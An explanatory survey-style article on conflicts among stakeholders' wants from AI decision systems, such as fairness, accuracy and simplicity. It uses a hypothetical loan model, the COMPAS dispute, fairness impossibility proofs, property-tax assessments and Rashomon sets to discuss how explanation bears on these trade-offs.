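# Trade-offs between what different stakeholders want from AI systems, and how explanation affects them

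## The parties to an AI system, what they want, and what explaining adds

The stakeholders of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are the people and organisations that build, deploy, use or regulate it, or are affected by its decisions. Some care most about accurate output, others about fair treatment, privacy or keeping a company's methods secret, and a change that serves one of these wants can harm another. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable, call each of these wants a *desideratum* (plural *desiderata*). Many assume that explaining a system helps its stakeholders get what they want, but researchers disagree about whether it still helps when those wants conflict.

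### The parties to a loan decision

A hypothetical bank uses a statistical model to score loan applicants. The model turns the answers on an applicant's form into a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the risk of default. A loan officer looks at the number and decides, normally refusing anyone above 0.5. The bank resembles one in a scenario that State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) presented to legal experts in *The explanation dialogues*, except that their bank had no loan officer and the score alone decided the outcome.

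*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) sorts stakeholders into five classes and discusses two important desiderata for each. Each class has a counterpart at the bank.

| Class | In the loan example | Two typical desiderata |
|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | Applicants | Fairness; decisions made on morally acceptable grounds |
| Users | Loan officers | Usability; trust that matches the system's reliability |
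| Developers | The team that builds the model | Verification (checking that the model works as intended); performance |
| Deployers | The bank | Acceptance of the system; compliance with the law |
| Regulators | The financial supervisor | Trustworthiness; accountability (being able to say who is to blame for a mistake) |

These pairs come from a longer list of 29 desiderata, which Langer and colleagues drew from more than 100 publications. The list is a weaker guide to what people want than its length suggests. Most of the publications only assert that explanation serves a desideratum, and a minority test whether it does. Where a publication did not say who held a desideratum, Langer and colleagues decided who did, mostly by common sense.

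The way stakeholders are divided into classes affects which conflicts one can see. The earlier *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) divided the field into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and found their concerns broadly compatible, though not identical. But it counted the employees who operate an insurance company's pricing tool, the company's director and its clients all as "users". On the same principle, the loan officer, the bank's management and the refused applicant would all be users, which would hide the conflicts among them. The five-class division puts them in separate classes. It remains in use, for example in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), which deals with the European Union's AI Act.

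The classes are roles, and one person can hold several. A loan officer who applies for a mortgage at her own bank is both a user and an affected party. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took up the viewpoints of roles other than their own.

### Kinds of explanation

In this field, an explanation is information that someone gives to help another person understand a system or one of its outputs. The bank can get this information in two ways.

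A lender can use an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow directly. For example, it could use a short list of rules that refuses anyone with two missed payments in the past year, refuses anyone else who asks for more than half a year's income, and approves the rest. Langer and colleagues warn that such models may predict less accurately, and that in practice they are often understandable only to people with some expertise.

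The bank can instead keep a complex model and use a separate method to explain its outputs afterwards. The result is called a *post-hoc explanation*. Two types matter most here.

*Feature attribution* assigns each input a number for how much it affected the output. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.30 and one applicant scores 0.62. SHAP, a popular attribution method, divides the difference of 0.32 among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. It might assign +0.20 to a short employment history, +0.15 to the size of the loan, +0.05 to age and −0.08 to savings, which add up to exactly 0.32.

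A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. For example, if this applicant had asked for 4,000 euros instead of 6,000, the score would have been 0.48 and the bank would have made the loan. Some tools produce several counterfactuals so the applicant can choose the easiest change. State and colleagues showed their experts both types of explanation, along with a method that gives one rule for the actual decision and one for the opposite. They also found that the SHAP software had been downloaded 193 million times by February 2024, compared with 1.5 million for DiCE, a counterfactual tool.

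The choice between these types of explanation affects what the applicant can do and what she finds out. The counterfactual gives her something to do, which a list of contributions does not. But the list shows that her age counted against her, which a counterfactual about the size of the loan would not reveal.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one decision, while a *global* explanation covers the model as a whole, for instance by giving the average weight of each input over all applicants. Local explanations generalize poorly to other decisions. Winikoff and colleagues describe a loan decision in which salary was the key factor only while certain other factors stayed within a certain range. Global explanations are more complex and harder to understand. Langer and colleagues expect applicants to care mainly about how the system treated them individually, which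 calls for local explanation, and regulators to care about general patterns, which calls for global explanation. An applicant and a regulator who both want fairness may therefore need different explanations from the bank.

### From explanation to satisfaction

Langer and colleagues describe a chain of steps by which an explanation can satisfy a stakeholder. Suppose a bank runs SHAP on an application it refused. This produces information, such as a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the score. The chart helps the applicant understand, to some degree, how the model reached her score. That understanding affects whether her desiderata are satisfied. For example, she may now be able to judge whether the bank treated her fairly. If her desiderata remain unsatisfied, the bank has reason to try another explanation.

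The model is mainly useful for diagnosis, because each link can fail separately. A method may produce the wrong information for the purpose, or it may produce the right information in a form the reader can't use. The second is roughly what State and colleagues found. Nine legal experts completed their questionnaire and six gave interviews, and they concluded that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. The sample is very small, and State and colleagues don't claim that their findings generalize. Still, the participants were specialists in European data protection law, and the average loan applicant is unlikely to do better. One can test this link directly by asking readers to predict what the AI model would output for a given profile, or how changing one input would affect the output.

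Context affects the later links of the chain. A rushed loan officer will get less out of the same chart than a colleague who has time to study it. The outcome also matters, since a refused applicant may badly need an explanation that an approved one has little use for. Langer and colleagues cite Kizilcec's finding that explanatory information changed people's judgments of a decision's fairness only when the outcome had violated their expectations.

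"Satisfaction", the last step in the chain, has two facets. A desideratum is *substantially* satisfied when the system has the property the stakeholder wants. It is *epistemically* satisfied when the stakeholder can tell whether, and how far, the system has it. For example, a scoring model could be fair without any applicant being able to tell, or unfair in a way that everyone can see.

Sometimes the same understanding serves both facets. The loan officer, for example, wants to keep her autonomy, meaning that she still makes real decisions herself. If she learns that the model ignores recent pay rises, she can tell how much room she has for her own judgement, and she can use it right away by overruling a score.

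An explanation can reveal that a model violates an ethical standard without fixing the violation. If an explanation shows a supervisor that the model marks people down for living in a poor district, the model will keep doing so until somebody rebuilds it. Langer and colleagues say that epistemic satisfaction often enables substantial satisfaction. This seems right for a supervisor who can order changes, but it is much less clear for an applicant who learns the same fact and has no such power.

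Langer and colleagues argue that understanding a system better helps a person judge how far to trust it, but may also lower her trust because she has seen where it fails. The drop in trust is a loss if the loan officer wants to trust the system, but not if she wants to trust it as much as it deserves, which is how the paper defines the desideratum in its list. The bank needs its officers to accept the system, so it may see the drop as a loss either way.

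Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, applied the distinction to fairness. From 175 articles they extracted seven typical claims about what explanation does for fairness and sorted them by facet. Claims that explanation lets people report on unfairness are epistemic, and claims that it lets them reduce unfairness are substantial. They found that many of the claims were vague about which kind of fairness they meant and how explanation would produce it. They also found errors on the epistemic side, where explanation ought to be strongest. A low attribution for gender does not prove that a model approves men and women at equal rates, because other inputs can correlate with gender and carry the same information, but some authors read it as proof. An applicant who sees "gender: 0" on her chart may likewise believe she knows that the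 model is fair when she doesn't. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, states that post-hoc methods cannot certify fairness. This does not contradict the weaker claim by Langer and colleagues that explanatory information can *contribute* to the epistemic facet of every desideratum.

### Trade-offs and the Pareto frontier

A trade-off exists when people can get more of one thing they want only by giving up some of another. People claim trade-offs more often than they demonstrate them, and a small example with invented numbers shows what a demonstration requires. Suppose the bank's developers have built four models and measured how often each predicts repayment correctly and how far apart its approval rates are for two groups of applicants.

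| Model | Correct predictions | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 12 points |
| B | 80% | 5 points |
| C | 76% | 2 points |
| D | 78% | 9 points |

One design *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every desideratum and better on at least one. Model B dominates model D because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap. No model in the table dominates A, B or C, so these three make up the *Pareto frontier*, the set of designs that can't be improved on one desideratum without getting worse on another.

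If the bank currently runs D, it can improve accuracy and make approval rates more equal by switching to B, so a manager who defends D by saying that fairness requires giving up accuracy is mistaken. Along the frontier, the bank does have to give up accuracy to make approval rates more equal, but the amount varies. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by two points and narrows the approval gap by seven. Moving from B to C lowers accuracy by four more points and narrows the gap by only three more. The best choice among the three depends on how much weight each party's wants deserve, which the table doesn't show.

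A frontier also depends on which designs the developers have considered. If they found a model E with 82% accuracy and a gap of four points, it would dominate both A and B, and they would no longer face the hard choice between those two. Much of the dispute over whether trade-offs are real is about whether a model like E exists and whether anyone has looked for it.

The frontier can also shift over time. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models lending as a system in which today's decisions change future applicants, and studies the effects using aggregate US credit-score data. It finds that, some time after deployment, a lending policy that neglects fairness can leave somebody worse off than a fairer policy would have, and nobody better off. In the terms above, the unfair policy is dominated, but a comparison made at launch could miss this. The analysis relies on stylised assumptions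 about how populations respond, and on separate score thresholds for different groups, which the law may restrict in lending. It shows that this outcome is possible, but provides little evidence of how often it occurs at real banks.

### Four kinds of conflict

A single party can have conflicting goals. The bank wants to be open about its scoring because the law requires it, but it also wants to prevent gaming, in which applicants change their answers to get a better score without becoming more likely to repay.

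Conflict between parties is more familiar. For *The Many Faces of Fairness*, Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 employees of Kiva, a nonprofit whose website lets members of the public fund small loans, mostly to people without access to ordinary finance. Kiva's research had indicated that many of the loans that do the most good are also the riskiest. If the site promotes safe loans to protect lenders, some of the neediest borrowers go without, but if it promotes the riskier ones, lenders may lose their money. One employee rejected this description, in effect questioning whether Kiva is on the frontier at all. A lender who puts 25 dollars into a safe loan gets it back and can lend it again, so low risk and high impact may go together over several rounds.

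Parties can also agree on what they want but disagree about how much of it is enough. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked people without AI training to assess a credit-rating model built on records of 1,000 applicants and to say how much unfairness they would tolerate, from 0 to 100%. The 26 participants whose answers the researchers analysed allowed an average of 6% for the most common way of checking fairness by age, and 3.2% for the most common way of checking it for foreign workers. Developers often use a limit of about 10%, and a common legal benchmark allows 20%. These figures come from different measures, and some are based on only a handful of people. The researchers also didn't ask participants to weigh their limits against lower accuracy or refused loans, and people who faced that trade-off might accept more unfairness. Even so, a bank could meet the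 legal benchmark and still be much less fair than these participants would accept.

The fourth kind of conflict is over what a word means, usually "fair". If 80 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay and 60 of 100 in another would, a flawless model approves exactly those people. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, so the model satisfies *equal opportunity*, which requires that qualified applicants in each group have the same chance of approval. But the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, so it fails *demographic parity*, which requires equal rates. Both are standard definitions of fairness. Demographic parity is among those that AI experts use most, but none of the 26 participants chose it. They most often chose *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that the result stay the same if only a trait such as the applicant's age changes. They picked it 31 times out of 128,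 and 28 times they preferred to define their own measure.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 people write their own fairness criteria from scratch. One participant wanted to know how often the model gives a good rating to foreign workers who deserve one but have paid late in the past. A bank could satisfy every standard fairness measure without computing that number.

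The same problem arises among professionals who share an employer and a mission. Smith and colleagues found four conceptions of fairness among Kiva employees, based on good consequences, equal opportunity, the borrower's worthiness and the organisation's duties. Even equal opportunity alone could support opposite decisions. Lenders have historically neglected women, which seems a reason to promote loans to them, but on Kiva's site women get funded more readily than men. Whether equal opportunity favours promoting women's loans therefore depends on whether it is measured worldwide or only on the site.

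A table like the one for the four models can't help with this last kind of conflict until the parties agree on what goes in the columns. Explanation might help them agree, or at least show them that they had been talking about different things. Whether it does depends partly on the purpose of the explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists five purposes, among them making people readier to adopt a system and exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it. A bank may write its explanation to make people readier to adopt its system, while a refused applicant will read it for faulty reasoning that someone could correct.

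Researchers who have considered these conflicts lean towards one of three views. The first is that some conflicts are built into what the parties want, and no amount of skill or understanding will remove them. The second is that most conflicts come from poor designs or poor information, and people who understand the system better can avoid them. The third is that explanations favour whoever gives them, so explaining a system can shift the advantage between the parties without reducing the conflict.

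## The view that some conflicts are built in

The first view rests mainly on mathematical proofs about fairness. These proofs grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Reporters obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, and treats any score above 4 as higher risk.

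| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied with figures like those in the last row, which showed that a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in an academic rejoinder titled *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that the reporters had failed to show racial bias. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a processing error that had inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. But the error barely changed the figures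 in the two middle rows, so correcting it did not settle the dispute.

Neither side had made serious calculation errors. The open question was whether a better tool could have satisfied both. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that four groups of scholars, working independently, all found that it could not.

### Why the two standards collide

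The shortest demonstration comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. It carries over directly to the bank. Suppose the bank refuses everyone whom its model flags as a likely defaulter. Four quantities describe how this works out for one group of applicants:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would default.
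- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the model wrongly flags.

In a group of N applicants, pN would default, and the model flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of good payers flagged is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the number of good payers, which is (1 − p)N, gives

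FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates (p), their false positive rates (FPR) must also differ. This follows from how these quantities are defined and requires no assumptions about how the model works, so it applies equally to a loan officer deciding by instinct.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have default rates of 50% and 25%, and a model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 in both.

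| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 250 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 200 |
| All applicants flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Good payers flagged | 100 | 50 |
| All good payers | 500 | 750 |
| FPR | 20% | 6.7% |

A good payer in group 1 is three times as likely to get a refusal as a good payer in group 2.

Each of these quantities matters to someone at the bank. The loan officer wants PPV to be equal so that a flag means the same thing for applicants in either group. Otherwise, she would have a reason to take the applicant's group into account. Good payers in group 1 want FPR to be equal, which is the equal opportunity standard from the previous section. The bank's management wants FNR to be low in both groups, since every missed defaulter costs money, while a supervisor who worries about people taking on debts they can't repay may want it to be equal. Another supervisor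 might look only at approval rates and object that they are 50% in one group and 75% in the other.

The bank can choose which standard to give up. It could keep PPV at 0.8 in both groups and lower group 1's FPR to 6.7%, but the formula then requires an FNR of 73% in that group, so the model would catch only 133 of its 500 defaulters. Chouldechova calculated that doing the same with the COMPAS data would raise the FNR for black defendants to around 70%. She thinks it is better in at least some cases to give up equal PPV, which one can do by setting different cut-offs for different groups. ProPublica reported that when she reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that errors were equally common in both groups, flags were right 69% of the time for black defendants, up from 63%, and still 59% for white defendants. A flag would then have been noticeably stronger evidence against a black defendant than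 against a white one.

A lender may not even be able to draw up the table, because US law bars creditors from collecting demographic information in connection with a credit transaction (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022, *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*).

### The same result for scores

The bank's model produces a probability and not just a flag, and one might hope that the finer output leaves more room. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it doesn't. They consider three conditions:

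- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who score 0.3, 30% default, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the negative class*: good payers get the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: defaulters get the same average score in both groups.

Calibration is the loan officer's demand that a score should mean what it appears to mean. The two balance conditions reflect the idea that people who will behave alike should get similar scores. Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three conditions can hold together only when the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

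The proof is short enough to follow with the two groups above. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of defaulters in it. Call the average score of a good payer x and the average score of a defaulter y. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so

500x + 500y = 500 (group 1)

750x + 250y = 250 (group 2).

The first equation gives y = 1 − x and the second gives y = 1 − 3x. Both hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, so every good payer must score 0 and every defaulter must score 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and other solutions would exist. One of them is to give everybody the same score, which is even-handed but doesn't help a lender tell good payers from defaulters.

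Relaxing the conditions a little doesn't help much, because a score can come close to satisfying all three only when the situation is close to one of the two exceptions.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how much unfairness is left over in the ordinary case. They assume that scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. A weighted sum of miscalibration and imbalance then equals what they call the total unfairness budget:

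budget = mean squared error × (group 1's share of defaulters − group 1's share of good payers).

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between a person's score and what actually happened, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. In the example, group 1 supplies 500 of the 750 defaulters and 500 of the 1,250 good payers, a difference of about 27 percentage points. If flagged applicants score 0.8 and everyone else scores 0.12, the mean squared error is 0.126 and the budget is about 0.034. Roughly 40% of the budget comes from the higher scores of group 1's good payers. The rest arises because approved applicants all have the same score, even though 20% of them default in group 1 and only 6.7% in group 2. The table of flags doesn't show this difference, because flagged applicants default at the same rate in both groups.

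A change that doesn't affect the mean squared error can therefore only move unfairness from one form to another, and a change that makes predictions worse increases the total. On benchmark data, Elzayn and Goldin found that many techniques for making models fairer mostly replace one fairness violation with another. But unfairness in one direction cancels unfairness in the other, so a small total doesn't guarantee that every part of it is small.

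### The cost of a fairness constraint

Better predictions shrink the total, but a party that insists on a particular measure of fairness may still have to accept lower accuracy. Suppose the bank's developers already have the most accurate model their data allow, at one end of the Pareto frontier. A fairness requirement rules out some candidate models and adds none, so the best one left can't be more accurate than the one they had. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *SoK* about accuracy on the training data, and note that it also applies to a requirement that the model be interpretable. If the most accurate model already meets the requirement, no accuracy is lost.

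Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) why equalising refusal rates usually increases defaults. When scores are accurate probabilities of default, the best rule applies a single cut-off to everyone. Equal refusal rates generally require a separate cut-off for each group. The bank might then have to refuse an applicant from group 2 who scores 0.4 and lend to one from group 1 who scores 0.6. Each swap adds 0.2 expected defaults, and the refused applicant can fairly complain that the bank lent to a riskier person.

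They estimated the size of the effect with the Broward County data, using their own risk model and assuming that judges detain 30% of defendants. Compared with a single cut-off, they estimated that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9% if black and white defendants were detained at equal rates, by 7% if false positive rates were equal, and by 4% if detention rates were equal only among people with similar numbers of prior convictions. However, the single cut-off detains 32% of the black defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14% of the white defendants who would not. The estimates cover 3,377 people in one county and leave out any long-term effects of detention, so they show that the effect can be substantial but are little guide to its size elsewhere, let alone in lending.

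Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show that equal base rates don't remove this conflict. Two groups can have the same average risk while one has more high-risk people. A single cut-off then refuses more of that group, including more people who would have repaid. A score can satisfy all three of Kleinberg's conditions in this case, but the most accurate decision rule will typically still produce unequal errors.

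All of this concerns a bank at the frontier. Elsewhere, accuracy and fairness can improve together. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) found this in US property-tax assessments. They agree that a trade-off is inevitable in theory if the most accurate model makes different errors across groups. When nobody can improve predictions for the group that fares worst, a lender or assessor can equalize them only by making predictions worse for everyone else.

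Fairness also provably conflicts with other goals. Datta and colleagues cite a proof that exactly equal error rates are impossible under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a model.

### When simplicity costs fairness

The conflicts described so far arise whether or not anyone understands the model. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) describes one that arises from making a model easier to understand.

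In their setting, a lender ranks applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group and makes loans from the top of the list until the money runs out. They assume that an applicant's true quality depends on her features, such as income or savings, and not on her group. Disadvantage means that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people rises as the features get better. They also rule out coincidental ties between averages. A *simple* model sorts applicants into cells by fixing the values of some features and ignoring the others, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Small decision trees and the three-rule list from the previous section fit this description. *Efficiency* is the average quality of the people accepted, and *equity* is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

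Their main theorem is that for every simple model, some more complex model does at least as well on efficiency and equity however many loans the lender makes, and strictly better on both for some number of loans.

In an invented example, a bank has money for 300 loans, and 600 people with steady jobs apply. Of these applicants, 400 have savings and repay 95% of the time; 300 of them are from the advantaged group and 100 from the disadvantaged group. The other 200 have no savings and repay 80% of the time, and 100 of them come from each group.

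| How the bank chooses | Expected loans repaid | Expected loans to the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| By lot among everyone with a job | 270 | 100 |
| Disadvantaged savers first, then by lot among the rest | 273 | 140 |
| By lot among advantaged people with a job | 274 | 0 |
| By lot among savers, whatever their group | 285 | 75 |

The first row shows the simple model, which uses only jobs. The model in the second row does better on both measures because it separates out people whom the simple model had grouped with worse risks.

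The third row illustrates another theorem in the paper. Once the bank ignores savings, an applicant's group becomes a clue to them, because half of the disadvantaged job-holders have no savings, compared with only a quarter of the advantaged ones. A bank that cares only about repayment then gains by discriminating. If it looked at savings directly, it would learn nothing more from an applicant's group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a real-world parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect.

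The complex model that most developers would build, shown in the fourth row, raises repayment but lowers equity. The theorem shows only that some complex model improves on the simple one in both respects, and the one in the second row does so by treating applicants differently according to group. The law may forbid this when the groups are defined by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that disadvantaged groups can also be defined by geography or schooling, which institutions often take into account openly.

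The theorem also doesn't measure how much a lender loses by using a simple model, and in the example the dominating rule gains only three repaid loans. Ferry and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the number of features available to a model, and the resulting trade-off between fairness and simplicity depended heavily on the data. The proof leaves out the benefits of being able to inspect a model. A supervisor might reasonably accept a slightly dominated rule list because she can check it for discrimination herself, but she can't assume that being simple makes it fair.

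### What this leaves for explanation to do

If the proofs apply to the bank's situation, an explanation can show the parties that their aims conflict, but it can't remove the conflict. The loan officer wants flags to mean the same in both groups, and the good payer wants an equal chance of approval. Each can learn from an explanation exactly how far the model falls short, which satisfies both desiderata epistemically, but the model can substantially satisfy at most one of them.

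Even that requires a global explanation, such as the table of flags above, because a SHAP chart for one applicant doesn't show base rates or error rates. Such an explanation might not make the parties any happier, either. Datta and colleagues cite research in which people who understood demographic parity better felt more negatively about it.

Explaining the conflict can still spare people a pointless argument. In the COMPAS dispute, each side treated the other's statistic as a mistake or a distraction. If both sides had known the formula, they could have argued about which kind of error matters more.

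### Replies

The theorems apply only when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Both conditions are common, but the size of the conflict depends on how much the base rates differ and how imperfect the prediction is. With default rates of 5% and 6%, and the same PPV and FNR as before, the two groups' false positive rates would be about 1.1% and 1.3%, a difference few applicants would complain about. Elzayn and Goldin show that the impossibility need not hold when the model predicts an amount, such as how much of a loan the bank will recover, instead of a yes or no.

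Critics can also question the base rates. Chouldechova notes that the COMPAS data record arrests, not crimes, at a time when American police were solving 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders in one group get caught more often, the measured gap between the groups partly reflects policing. A bank has a similar problem because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Better measurement could shrink or widen the gap.

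Base rates may also change in response to the system, because people behave differently when they know what it rewards. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models this and finds that equal error rates and equal predictive value can then both be achieved, but only if people in different groups receive different rewards or penalties for the same classification. At the bank, two approved applicants with the same score might be charged different interest rates because they belong to different groups. This moves the inequality from the decision to its consequences, and the applicants seem unlikely to consider that a solution.

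A more philosophical reply is that some of these measures are not requirements of fairness. Suppose every score is exactly right and the bank applies one cut-off to everybody. If more people in group 1 have high scores, more of its good payers will fall above the cut-off, even though the bank has held everyone to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue on these grounds that error rates are a poor guide to whether a decision-maker discriminates. The philosopher Brian Hedden similarly argues that fairness may require calibration within groups but does not require equal error rates.

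Others think error rates matter in their own right. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro told ProPublica that without equal error rates, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. Calibration alone also permits obvious abuses. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both groups, 20% would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk above 30%. He uses black defendants' records to sort them into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives each of them 20%. His scores are calibrated and he applies the same cut-off to everyone, yet he detains only black defendants.

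Rejecting a single measure wouldn't resolve the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that no two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration can both hold when base rates differ, so the philosophers would have to reject two of the three. Even then, they would have shown only that the bank can refuse the good payer in group 1 without being unfair. She would still want the same chance of a loan as the good payer in group 2.

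## The view that most conflicts can be avoided, and that understanding helps

Researchers who hold this view think few systems in use are anywhere near the Pareto frontier, and the impossibility proofs don't show otherwise. If they're right, the bank, its applicants and its supervisor can often all gain from the same change, and people who understand the system are more likely to find that change.

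### Property taxes

The largest body of evidence comes from American property taxes. Local governments tax homes in proportion to their value, so an assessor has to estimate what each home would sell for. The assessor usually knows a few facts, such as size and age, while buyers have walked through the house. Estimates based on so little information tend to cluster around the local average. If two houses would sell for $100,000 and $300,000 and the assessor values both at $200,000, the owner of the cheaper house pays tax on twice its value, while the other owner pays tax on two thirds of its value. Economists call such a tax regressive, and Smith and colleagues use regressivity as their measure of unfairness in their property-tax study.

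They collected 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties, and found that 98% of the counties had regressive assessments. Counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have fairer ones. To find out whether improving one would improve the other, they built simulated valuation models for each county. A sparse model used three facts about each property, and a richer one used up to twelve more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of the 2,059 counties with enough data, and in 907 of those both improved.

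A model with three facts about a house is easy to beat, so they also ran a harder test that started from the assessors' actual valuations and added free Census data about the neighbourhood, such as income and education. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those. This is better evidence about real systems, but the result is more modest, since the new data did not significantly change both measures in 85% of the counties.

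Why do the two go together? Better information spreads the estimates out. If a new model values the two houses at $130,000 and $270,000, its errors are smaller and the tax is closer to proportional. For two models with the same average prediction, Smith and colleagues show that the gain in fairness depends on a simple sum, here in terms of the logarithm of price:

gain in fairness ∝ (increase in the variance of predictions) + (decrease in mean squared error).

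A more accurate model is therefore always fairer if its predictions are also more varied, but it can be less fair if the variance of its predictions falls by more than its error does.

Property tax appeals can make assessments more accurate but the tax less fair. Owners of expensive homes have more to gain from an appeal, and in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal usually makes an assessment more accurate by correcting a valuation that was too high, but these corrections go mostly to expensive homes, which makes the tax more regressive.

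The result also depends partly on how Smith and colleagues define fairness. A perfectly accurate assessment produces a perfectly proportional tax, so perfect accuracy also achieves fairness as they define it. But even a perfectly accurate lending model can produce unequal approval rates, so a supervisor who wants equal rates can't count on better data to achieve them.

When assessors reject statistical valuation models because the results are hard to explain, they keep a less accurate and less fair method in place. Only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used such models, and about a quarter of respondents named the difficulty of explaining the results to taxpayers as a reason for not using them. The survey was not representative, and a larger share believed that their existing methods worked at least as well. Cook County, by contrast, has used a complex tree-based model since 2019.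 It publishes the model's details along with its data, so researchers and journalists can read the code even if few homeowners ever will. Smith and colleagues report that the county has since cut the taxes of homeowners in the bottom 70% of the price range by more than a billion dollars.

### The Rashomon set

The assessors were short of data, but even a bank that already uses all its data well may have room for improvement, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same killing. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines the *Rashomon set* as all the models of a given class that perform about as well as the best one. The size of the set depends on the tolerance, which might be one percentage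 point of accuracy.

A hypothetical example shows how such models arise. A bank has 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two groups. Based on their forms, 600 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 10% chance, and 200 have a 50% chance. Any model that approves the 600 likely to repay and refuses the 200 unlikely to repay will be right for 540 of the 600 and 180 of the 200. It will also be right for 100 of the uncertain applicants, whichever of them it approves, so every such model is 82% accurate.

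Suppose the first group has 320 of the safe applicants and the second has 280, and each group has 100 of the uncertain ones. The bank might lend to uncertain applicants who have held a job for a long time (60 in the first group and 40 in the second) or to those who have savings (40 in the first and 60 in the second).

| Uncertain applicants who get a loan | Approved, first group | Approved, second group | Gap | Accuracy |
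|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a long employment history | 76% | 64% | 12 points | 82% |
| Those with savings | 72% | 68% | 4 points | 82% |

The second rule narrows the gap without lowering accuracy, but a bank that has tried only the first rule would think it had to accept lower accuracy to narrow the gap.

The coin tosses make this possible. If an applicant's form determined whether she would repay, changing a correct decision would always produce an error, and accurate models would have much less room to differ. Rudin and colleagues describe a second way that noise, or randomness in the outcomes, enlarges the set. When outcomes are noisy, developers find that complex models fit old data well but do worse on new data, so they switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share are about equally good.

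They also explain why a large Rashomon set tends to contain simple models. The argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a certain distance, as a deep decision tree often has a shallower tree that makes nearly the same predictions. If the set has room for four separate balls with that distance as their radius, each ball must contain a simple model, so the set contains at least four. The argument fails if no simple model comes close to the complex ones.

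*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, because so many good models exist, an algorithm that disadvantages a protected group nearly always has a less discriminatory alternative. If so, a bank that hasn't looked for one can't say that its disparities are necessary.

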